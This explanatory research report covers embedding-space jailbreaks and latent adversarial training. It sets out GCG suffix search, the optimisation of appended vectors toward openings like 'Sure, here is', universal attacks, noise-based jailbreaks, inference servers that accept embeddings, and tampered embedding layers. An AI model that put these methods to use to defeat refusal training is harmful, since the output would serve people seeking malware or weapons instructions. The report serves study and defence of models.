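# Embedding-space attacks on language models and latent adversarial training

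## What does a reader need to know about embeddings, jailbreaks and adversarial training?

An embedding-space attack alters the vectors a language model computes from its input text, without changing the text itself, to make the model produce output that its developers trained it to withhold. Latent adversarial training applies the same sort of alteration to vectors deeper inside the model during training, to make the model safer. The founding papers on both techniques date from 2023 and 2024, and their experiments mostly used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Both techniques borrow from adversarial training, a method that matured in computer vision. Adapting it to language models takes some care because of how they process text.

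### From text to next-token probabilities

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the request "Tell me how to build a bomb" as its running example. Before a model processes this request, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each of the seven words might become one token, though the split depends on the tokenizer. The model receives the tokens as a row of integers, each one an index into the vocabulary.

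The model's first operation replaces every integer with a vector. The model stores an embedding matrix with $d$ columns and one row per vocabulary entry, and it looks up the token's row, which is called the token's embedding. This is equivalent to multiplying the token's one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's index and zeros everywhere else, by the matrix. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives example sizes of about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 768 dimensions. In a model of that size, about 50,000 points in the 768-dimensional space correspond to tokens, and text can produce almost none of the other points at this step.

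The embedding then becomes the starting value of a running vector at its position, the residual stream. Each layer of the transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

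where $h_0$ is the embedding, the first $\Delta$ comes from the layer's attention part and the second from its feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bomb" can pick up something about "how to build". The feed-forward part works on each position separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a change to an embedding can reach every layer above. The paper also notes that many writers use "embedding" for the residual stream's vector at any layer. A narrower usage suits this subject better, in which an embedding is the vector looked up for a token, and a vector the model computes at any later layer is a hidden activation,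 or latent.

After the last layer the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

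Every step from the embedding lookup to the final probabilities is differentiable, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each coordinate of each embedding would raise or lower the probability of a given output. An attacker can use this gradient to alter the embeddings and change the model's prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how interpretability researchers use such gradients to find which input tokens a prediction is sensitive to.

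### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable, and then fine-tune them to decline certain requests. This refusal training makes the model very likely to answer the bomb request with an opening like "I'm sorry" and very unlikely to start with something like "Sure, here is". It doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned before. Zou and colleagues describe such methods as after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content.

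A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a single jailbreak attack as a transformation that maps a harmful request to a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the request in Base64. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, setting up scenarios that led the model to comply.

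To automate the search, an attacker needs a number to optimise. Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the response opens by affirming the request, as in "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If $x_{1:n}$ are the tokens of the prompt and $x^\star$ the tokens of the desired opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star \mid x_{1:n}),$$

and the attacker wants it as low as possible. The bet is that a model which has begun this way will go on to supply the rest. Aiming at a complete set of instructions would single out one answer where many would do. Aiming only at the word "Sure" has a different weakness, since a suffix such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would satisfy it.

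To attack a model that takes images, an attacker can compute the gradient and nudge every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Tokens can't be nudged this way, because there is no token one per cent of the way from "bomb" to "cake". An attacker who follows the gradient from a token's embedding almost always arrives at a vector that belongs to no token. An embedding-space attack feeds that vector to the model anyway, but an attacker who needs text that someone can type has to search over combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and trying every single-token swap in one such suffix would take a million runs of the model. Earlier automatic methods mostly failed at this search. Zou and colleagues tried two of them, PEZ and GBDA, on the open chat model Vicuna-7B, and neither made it output any of 100 target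 strings exactly.

Zou and colleagues' own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is the standard example of a discrete attack, meaning one made of real tokens. It appends a 20-token suffix to the request and improves it over many steps. At each step, GCG takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position, which gives a rough linear estimate of how each possible replacement token would change the loss. It shortlists the 256 most promising replacements per position, draws 512 candidate suffixes at random from that pool, each with one token changed, runs the model on all of them to get their true losses, and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps, or about 256,000 candidate evaluations per suffix. In their 2023 tests, GCG succeeded on 99% of individual harmful requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Computing a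 suffix requires the model's weights, but the suffix itself is ordinary text, and suffixes optimised on open models also worked, less reliably, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers still use GCG as a benchmark, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of how researchers score attacks, includes it among five of the most used methods.

### Adversarial training

The usual mathematical form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. They wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

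$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, it searches for the perturbation $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss under that perturbation low on average over the data. In practice, a training program attacks each batch of examples with the current model, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch.

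The set $S$ needs a limit, since an attacker with unlimited freedom could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The common choice is a norm ball, $S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$, where ε is the perturbation budget. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change in each coordinate to ε, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the length of the whole perturbation vector to ε. In 768 dimensions, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of almost 2.8, so ε is of little use for judging an attack's strength unless the norm is also given.

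Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way of approximating the inner maximum. It begins at the original input or at a random point in the ball, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient tells for each coordinate whether to go up or down, α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the point to the ball whenever a step has left it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball that means clipping each coordinate; for an $\ell_2$ ball it means shortening the perturbation. (The name says descent although the loss here goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative loss.)

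PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. After training against PGD, their best classifiers kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. Any protection from such training covers only the perturbations in $S$. Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that vision systems almost never use such defences in practice, citing the computation they require, the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs and the narrow range of attacks they stop.

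The first difficulty with a language model is that its input $x$ is a row of integers, so $x+\delta$ has no meaning. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compare two choices of $S$. One is the set of token suffixes, which requires running the combinatorial search inside the training loop. The other is a norm ball around each token's embedding, where gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations instead.

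A second difficulty concerns what the attack should aim at. The minimax formula describes an untargeted attack, which only pushes the model away from the correct output $y$. A targeted attack pushes it towards a chosen output $\hat{y}$:

$$\delta_{\text{untargeted}} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta_{\text{targeted}} = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat{y}).$$

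The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks is modest for a classifier with ten labels, because pushing hard enough away from the right label produces a wrong one. A language model can be wrong in far more ways. If $y$ is "Sorry, I can't do that", an untargeted attack may produce instructions for a bomb, but gibberish or a differently worded refusal would also raise the loss. GCG is targeted, with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" as $\hat{y}$. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that training against a targeted attack departs from the standard formula. It is no longer strictly a minimax problem, because the attack lowers the loss on the harmful answer while the training step may also raise the probability of the safe one.

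### What an attack success rate measures

Papers on these methods mostly report attack success rates, the share of test requests on which an attack obtained the unwanted output. The rate depends on how many tries the attack gets and on who or what decides whether an output counts as a success.

The number of tries an attack gets can greatly affect its measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison in which GCG scored 31% on a Llama 2 model and a rival method scored 89%. GCG had one response per request, while the rival had 392. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, sampled 50 highly random responses to each, and got a success rate of 83%. The same caution applies to embedding-space attacks. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn,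 Dobre and colleagues, 2024) checks the model's output 20 times during an attack and by default counts a success if any check finds the unwanted output.

Early work often used a list of phrases to decide whether an attack had succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of about thirty strings, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!", so gibberish is counted as a success. Later papers mostly use a judge model, a second language model that labels each response harmful or harmless. Schwinn and colleagues and Xhonneux and colleagues both use the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

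A judge's mistakes feed straight into the result. If α is now the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate is nevertheless 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. This is a concern for research on defences because a defence can change the style of a model's answers, which can change the judge's error rates.

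*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures judge error using 6,642 human-verified labels. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures somewhat overstate judge error in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes many plain refusals that are easy to classify. They are still relevant to published attack success rates, which count only flagged responses. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper covers only text attacks, so it does not establish how badly judges err on the output of a model under an embedding-space attack.

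## How does an embedding-space attack work?

Someone who runs a language model on their own computer can skip the embedding lookup and feed any vectors into the first layer. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker adds a few vectors after the embeddings of a harmful request and, without changing the model's weights, adjusts those vectors by gradient steps until the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues described the attack in a few paragraphs (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2023), and Schwinn and colleagues gave a fuller account at NeurIPS in 2024.

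### The loss and the update rule

Let $e$ be the embeddings of the request, with one row per token, and let $e_{\text{adv}}$ be a further block of rows that the attacker controls. The model $F$ receives the first block followed by the second, written $e\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}$. As with GCG, the attacker chooses an affirmative opening as the target $y$ and minimises the same loss, known as cross-entropy and written out here token by token:

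$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(e\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid e\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}},\, y_{<j}\big).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is close to zero when the model gives a high probability to the next token of the opening, given the tokens before it. An ordinary training step would use the gradient of this loss to change the weights. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the free vectors instead, and changes only those:

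$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{e_{\text{adv}}}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}^{t}),\, y\big)\Big).$$

This is the PGD update, again with step size α, but with two alterations. The plus has become a minus, because the attacker wants the loss on a chosen output to fall, and there is no projection. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign, although its text describes a minimisation.)

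At each step, the attacker updates all the free vectors at once by following the gradient, whereas GCG has to test hundreds of token swaps. This largely explains why the embedding-space attack needs much less computation.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes the length of a step independent of the gradient's size. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2023 that the attack also worked without the sign but needed roughly ten times as many steps. For the 2024 paper, they compared signed steps with plain gradient descent, gradient descent rescaled by its $\ell_2$ norm, and gradient descent with momentum, and found the signed version the most stable.

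Because the target covers only the opening of the answer, the attacker doesn't need to know the harmful content. In their 2024 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues kept keywords from the answer out of the optimisation, so anything the model wrote after the opening had to come from its own weights. They therefore also recommend the attack to researchers who want to find out what information a model has retained.

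Schwinn and colleagues sorted the responses from one attack on Llama 2 by the loss the attack had reached on the opening, and counted considerably more toxic responses at low losses than at high ones. But a low loss does not guarantee a harmful continuation. In the 2023 experiments, some responses started as intended and then got stuck repeating the same phrase. The 2024 evaluation also did not check whether the answers were correct, so fluent but wrong instructions would have counted as a success.

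### A toy example

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates instead of thousands, and that the attacker controls a single vector $(a, b)$ while the request stays fixed. Suppose also that the model's compliance score is

$$z = -2a + b,$$

and that the model complies when $z$ is above 0. The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). Their scores are −2, −0.5 and −1, so the model refuses whichever token the attacker types.

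The logistic function turns the score $z$ into a probability of compliance, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $-\log p$. The loss falls when $a$ goes down or $b$ goes up, so a signed step of 0.25 subtracts 0.25 from $a$ and adds 0.25 to $b$. Each step raises $z$ by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75. The attack starts from the token (1, 0) and runs as follows.

| Stage | Vector | Score $z$ | Probability of compliance | Model's response |
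|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, a real token | (1, 0) | −2 | 12% | refuses |
| After step 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | −1.25 | 22% | refuses |
| After step 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 38% | refuses |
| After step 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 56% | complies |
| Rounded to the nearest token | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 38% | refuses |

The second step happens to land on a real token, and the third moves to a point that matches no token. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ falls from 1.76 at the start to 0.88 after the third step. Plain gradient steps would therefore have shrunk as the attack approached its goal, but using only the slope's sign keeps every step the same length.

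In a real model, the score is a nonlinear function of the embedding, so the best direction changes from point to point and the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every step.

### One request or many

Schwinn and colleagues define two versions of the attack. An individual attack optimises a separate block of vectors for each request $i$:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}^{i}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}^{i}),\, y^i\big).$$

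A universal attack optimises one block for a whole set of $N$ requests, by minimising the average loss:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}),\, y^i\big).$$

The same vectors are appended to every request, although the requests and their target openings differ. A change that helps with one request but hurts with most others raises the average loss, so the optimisation tends to produce vectors that make the model agree regardless of the subject. Attackers hope these vectors will also work on requests that were not used in the optimisation. In the 2024 tests, vectors optimised on half of the HarmBench requests succeeded on over 90% of the other half for each of the three models reported.

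Appending the vectors makes the universal version easy to set up, because a block of five vectors fits after a prompt of any length. If the attacker instead perturbs the prompt's own embeddings, the perturbation needs one row for each token in that prompt.

More optimisation can make a universal attack worse. In an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues reported that vectors from the last step did worse than vectors from earlier steps, and that some attacks on Llama models improved when optimised on a quarter of the requests rather than half. They attributed the improvement to the smaller number of steps that comes with less data. Both observations look like overfitting, where the vectors get better at producing the exact target openings but worse at achieving the attacker's actual goal.

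### The same method as prompt tuning

Researchers were optimising free input vectors for harmless purposes before anyone used them to attack chat models. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a separate copy of it for each. They froze the weights $\theta$, put a block of trainable vectors $P_e$ in front of the embedded input $X_e$, and maximised

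$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta;\,\theta_P}\big(Y \mid [P_e; X_e]\big)$$

over a labelled dataset, where $Y$ is the correct answer and $\theta_P$ stands for the numbers in $P_e$, the only ones that the training changes. People call such a block a soft prompt, which is where the title *Soft Prompt Threats* comes from.

Maximising this probability over a dataset is the same as minimising the average of its negative logarithm. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the resulting loss for a prompt $p$ and a frozen model $M$ as

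$$\ell(p;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{loss}(M(p+x),\, y)\big],$$

where the plus sign means concatenation. Apart from the position of the free vectors, this is the objective of the universal attack. A universal attack is prompt tuning on a dataset of harmful requests paired with affirmative openings, and an individual attack is prompt tuning on a dataset with one entry.

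An embedding-space attack differs from ordinary prompt training in the data it uses. To train a prompt that classifies film reviews, a user supplies complete correct answers and hopes the prompt will also produce correct answers for new reviews. An attacker supplies only the first few words of each answer and relies on the model to continue them.

Prompt tuning gives some idea of how much a few vectors can do. Lester and colleagues tested it with Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. On the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, tuning the prompt alone matched the results of tuning all the weights. A five-vector prompt for that model contains 20,480 numbers. Even a single vector gave strong results on that model, while most of the smaller models needed more. Since a few vectors can turn a frozen model into a good classifier, it is less surprising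 that a few can switch off a refusal.

### Bounded and unbounded perturbations

The appended block has no limit on its size. The norm balls of Xhonneux and colleagues, by contrast, restrict changes to the prompt's own embeddings. If the prompt consists of tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and $E$ looks up their embeddings, the model receives

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1;\; \dots;\; E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

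The perturbed prompt has the same length as the original. Bounded perturbations are used mainly in training, where the prompt must remain recognisable as the same request.

An attacker chooses separately where to add the perturbation and whether to limit its size. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues added perturbations of unlimited size to the embeddings of either all the prompt's tokens or a fixed group of them. By 2024 they had switched to appending vectors to the prompt. An earlier version of the 2024 paper explains that attacking the instruction's own embeddings risks overfitting and could lower the quality of the generated text. This makes sense because the loss rewards the target opening. If the whole prompt can change, the optimisation could erase the content of the request and still obtain that opening, leaving the model with little to continue from.

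Schwinn and colleagues don't limit the size of the perturbation because they are interested in a model's worst-case behaviour. For images, a limit keeps the picture recognisable, but nobody looks at embeddings, and an attacker who controls the computer has no reason to keep them within a fixed distance of their original values.

In the toy example, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε around the token (1, 0), the highest score the attack can reach is −2 + 3ε, so it fails at any budget up to two thirds, however many steps it takes. An $\ell_2$ budget would have to exceed 0.89 for the attack to succeed. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), an $\ell_\infty$ budget of just over 0.17 is enough. The same ε can therefore prevent the attack around one token but not around another.

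An unbounded attack can also leave the vectors close to where they started. With signed steps, no coordinate can move further than the step size times the number of steps. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examines successful unrestricted attacks on the embeddings of the prompt itself, comparing the initial and final vectors by norm (length) and cosine similarity (direction). Both measures were very close to 1, so the vectors had hardly changed. The paper concludes that limits on geometric distance leave little room for adjusting the strength of such an attack.

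Tiny changes to an embedding can have a large effect partly because it has many coordinates. In the toy example, the attack raised the score by 2.25 by moving two coordinates, whose weights have an average size of 1.5, by 0.75 each. If the score were a linear function of 4,000 coordinates with the same average weight size, moving each by less than 0.0004 would raise it just as much. Real models are not linear and their embeddings may be scaled differently, so this figure only illustrates the effect.

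Larger perturbations can even make the attack less effective. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget Harry Potter, aiming to recover that knowledge. Larger perturbations were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers. Appending more vectors also lowered the success rate. They interpret both results as overfitting, because an attack with more freedom can more easily make the model produce the target opening without a useful answer after it.

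### Why rounding to real tokens fails

Each model has its own embedding space, so the finished vectors don't transfer directly to another model, and a service that accepts only text can't take them as input. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues tried converting the vectors to text by replacing each one with the token whose embedding is nearest. They found that this did not produce effective text attacks, in line with earlier work, though they give no success rate.

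In the toy example, the attack ends at (0.25, 0.75), on the compliance side of the boundary between refusal and compliance. Rounding to the nearest token, (0.5, 0.5), moves the vector a distance of 0.35, back across the boundary. That token scores −0.5, so the model refuses again. The optimisation did not account for the tokens' positions, so nothing ensured that the nearest one would be on the compliance side.

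No token in the toy example scores above 0, so no method of choosing one could have worked. Real models are easier to attack in this respect, because GCG shows that suffixes of ordinary tokens can succeed. But rounding an optimised block of vectors is a poor way to find those suffixes.

Khashabi and colleagues offer an explanation from work on harmless prompts. Each token has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors in the region around that embedding round to the same token. The model need not treat these vectors alike. Small differences between them can have large effects on the output because the input vectors pass through every layer of the network.

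To test how far this goes, they trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 models while pulling the prompts towards unrelated text. Their objective added a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p;\mathcal{D}) + \gamma\,\text{dist}(p,\, p_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the unrelated text, $\text{dist}$ is the distance between the prompt and the embeddings of that text, and γ sets the strength of the pull. They used 62 such texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some of them random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the trained prompts rounded to the chosen text with a word overlap of about 94% or more, at a relative cost in accuracy of 2% or less. The fifth task was slightly worse on both counts. One prompt graded film reviews about as accurately as an unrestricted prompt did, yet its nearest tokens spelled out a line of computer code for keeping a number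 within a range. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task had no advantage over those that rounded to irrelevant text. The loss of accuracy also shrank with model size, from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

The models were small by present standards, and none of the tasks involved refusals. The experiment also shows only that such prompts can be found by looking for them, not that every optimised prompt rounds to something irrelevant. It does rule out adding a penalty that keeps the attack vectors close to real tokens as a repair, because the optimisation can satisfy the penalty and still depend on the small remaining gap between vector and token.

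The measurements in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* suggest that attacks on the prompt's own embeddings can fail in an even simpler way. If the vectors barely move, the nearest token to each one is probably the token it started from, so rounding gives back the original request, which the model refuses. The same thing happens in the toy example if the attack starts from (0.5, 0.5). A single step to (0.25, 0.75) obtains compliance, but rounding undoes that step.

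Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens closest to a trained vector were often similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those closest to random vectors were not. But the nearest tokens for a whole prompt made little sense when read in sequence. Later work, such as LARGO (2025), turns optimised vectors into text without rounding them to the nearest tokens.

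## Why are these attacks treated as a threat, and to whom?

Only someone who can feed vectors of their choice into a model can carry out an embedding-space attack. This is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but not with text-only services such as ChatGPT. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly not studied these attacks because they were looking for attacks that would also work on closed models.

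Schwinn and colleagues replied that people can do much harm without a closed model. Someone who wants instructions for writing malicious software, or bots to argue with people on social media, can get them from a model on their own computer. Here the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. This is also a problem for the developer, because copied weights keep their refusal training but not the developer's filters or account bans, and nobody can recall them.

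### What the attacker needs

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and change, and what resources the attacker has. In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues ask anyone testing a defence to specify whether the model has a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text), which parts of the prompt the attacker may change, and how many tokens may change. They also ask testers to specify whether the attacker can use images or audio, what output the attacker wants, and whether the attack works on text or on embeddings.

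An attacker who has downloaded a model faces almost no restrictions in an embedding-space attack. They can decide whether there is a system prompt, add vectors wherever they help, and make those vectors any size. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing defences under loose assumptions about the attacker, because a defence tested only against a narrowly defined attacker may fail against one with slightly more freedom.

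Schwinn and colleagues give an example of such a failure that uses ordinary text. A defence published a month after GCG used a second model to check every substring of a prompt for harmful instructions. Its guarantee depended on the harmful instruction staying in the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues reworded a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities so that it asked for a script that can "do things" in software. They then optimised a suffix that made the model open its answer with the original, harmful wording. The checking model flagged neither the request nor the suffix.

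The attack described so far requires the attacker to submit vectors to the model and to have gradients for working out which vectors to submit. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) shows that an attacker can sometimes do without the gradients. Its method only adds independent Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings. On six open-weight models, this eventually produced an unsafe response to every request in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and the first success on a new request typically came within a minute. These figures measure how long a persistent attacker has to wait, not how often a single noisy prompt works. Some of the effect may come from repetition alone, as in the repeated sampling that Chouldechova and colleagues tried.

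*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses similar access to make a model's responses safer. It adjusts the embeddings of the prompt and treats the rest of the model as a black box. Control over the input vectors therefore seems to be enough to make a model's behaviour either safer or less safe.

Closed models are generally out of reach, but those that accept images or audio are a partial exception. A model that accepts images gives every user a kind of continuous input, as Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023. But the model processes the image before it reaches the language layers, so the attacker can't freely choose the resulting vectors.

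### Servers that accept vectors

Some of the software that companies use to run language models, such as the open-source engine vLLM, accepts embeddings over a network. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a client can send them in either a chat request or a plain completion request. In a chat request, blocks of embeddings can sit between pieces of ordinary text, so a user could type a harmful request and put an optimised block right after it, which is the form of attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied. In a completion request, the client must embed everything the model needs, including any system prompt, so an attacker could leave the system prompt out.

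The feature is off unless the operator sets a flag, and the documentation warns operators to set it only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape can cause crashes. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a more serious flaw in versions from 0.10.2 up to 0.11.1. A malicious input could corrupt the server's memory and might have let an attacker run code on it. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) adds that the first fix only switched the feature off by default, so operators who turned it on could still suffer crashes. vLLM now also limits such an input to 2 GiB of memory by default.

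These measures protect the server but would not protect the model's refusals. The vectors in an embedding-space attack have the right shape and use very little memory, so they would pass all of these checks.

Other serving software has the same feature. SGLang's basic generation endpoint accepts input embeddings as an alternative to text. NVIDIA offers the option in its NIM containers through the same vLLM flag, and its *Prompt Embeddings* notes that clients need the model's embedding layer or a compatible one. NVIDIA recommends the feature as a privacy measure for its Dynamo serving software, because customers can turn confidential text into vectors before sending it. Customers who can do this also have the access needed for an embedding-space attack.

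How much this widens the threat depends on what else the attacker has.

| What the attacker can reach | Can submit vectors | Can compute gradients | What is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text-only service | No | No | Text attacks only |
| A server that accepts vectors for a private model | Yes | No | Random noise, or trial and error |
| A server that accepts vectors for an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, on a downloaded copy | Optimising vectors at home and submitting them |
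| A downloaded copy of the model | Yes | Yes | Optimising vectors, and changing the weights as well |

An attacker gains little except the use of someone else's hardware from a server that runs an unmodified open-weight model, since they could run the same model privately. A server that runs a private model is more of a concern, because the attacker can't get the weights. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result to itself, an attacker might optimise vectors on the public version and try them on the private one. The vectors might transfer better than they do between unrelated models, because the two versions may have almost identical embeddings, but Schwinn and colleagues don't test this.

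An operator who accepts vectors also can't use the usual text filter on the input, because there is no text to read. Rounding each vector to the nearest token would recover something readable. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents an attack that alters the embeddings of the request in place. Its changes are too small to alter any token, so rounding would recover the original request, and a filter could then catch it. An attacker who expected this could try to make the vectors round to something harmless, as Khashabi and colleagues managed with prompts for classification tasks.

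All of this concerns software that an operator can configure to accept vectors. It is not evidence that the companies behind the leading closed models accept them from the public.

### Tampered copies of open models

Two papers from 2025 describe a different attacker, who gives the model to somebody else instead of using it. In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, the attacker takes an open model and adds code that alters the embeddings before they reach the first layer. The code doesn't have to be tailored to a particular request, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters or training data. The alteration has to stop the model from refusing without changing the topic of the request.

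*Embedding Poisoning* (2025) presents a related method that searches for small changes to the embeddings of high-risk words. It argues that platforms that distribute models concentrate on protecting parameters and should also verify the integrity of embeddings. If an attack leaves the weights file unchanged, checking that file will not detect it.

This makes the person or company that downloads the model a victim, since they believe the model they are deploying refuses harmful requests. This could happen, but it is perhaps not the main concern, because someone who can get a stranger to run their code can usually do more harm than making a chatbot more compliant. Ordinary caution about untrusted code would address both problems.

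### How capable the exposed models are

An embedding-space attack brings out knowledge and abilities that refusal training suppressed but can't add new ones, so its danger depends on what open-weight models can already do. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues supported their case that these attacks are a threat by noting that Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

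By 2026, people usually described the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was wider for computer security, where misuse is an obvious worry. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

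Later estimates disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese developers, who make many of the open-weight models, could grow to nine months because of tighter export controls on chips and new obstacles to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. It also gives Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public closed model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

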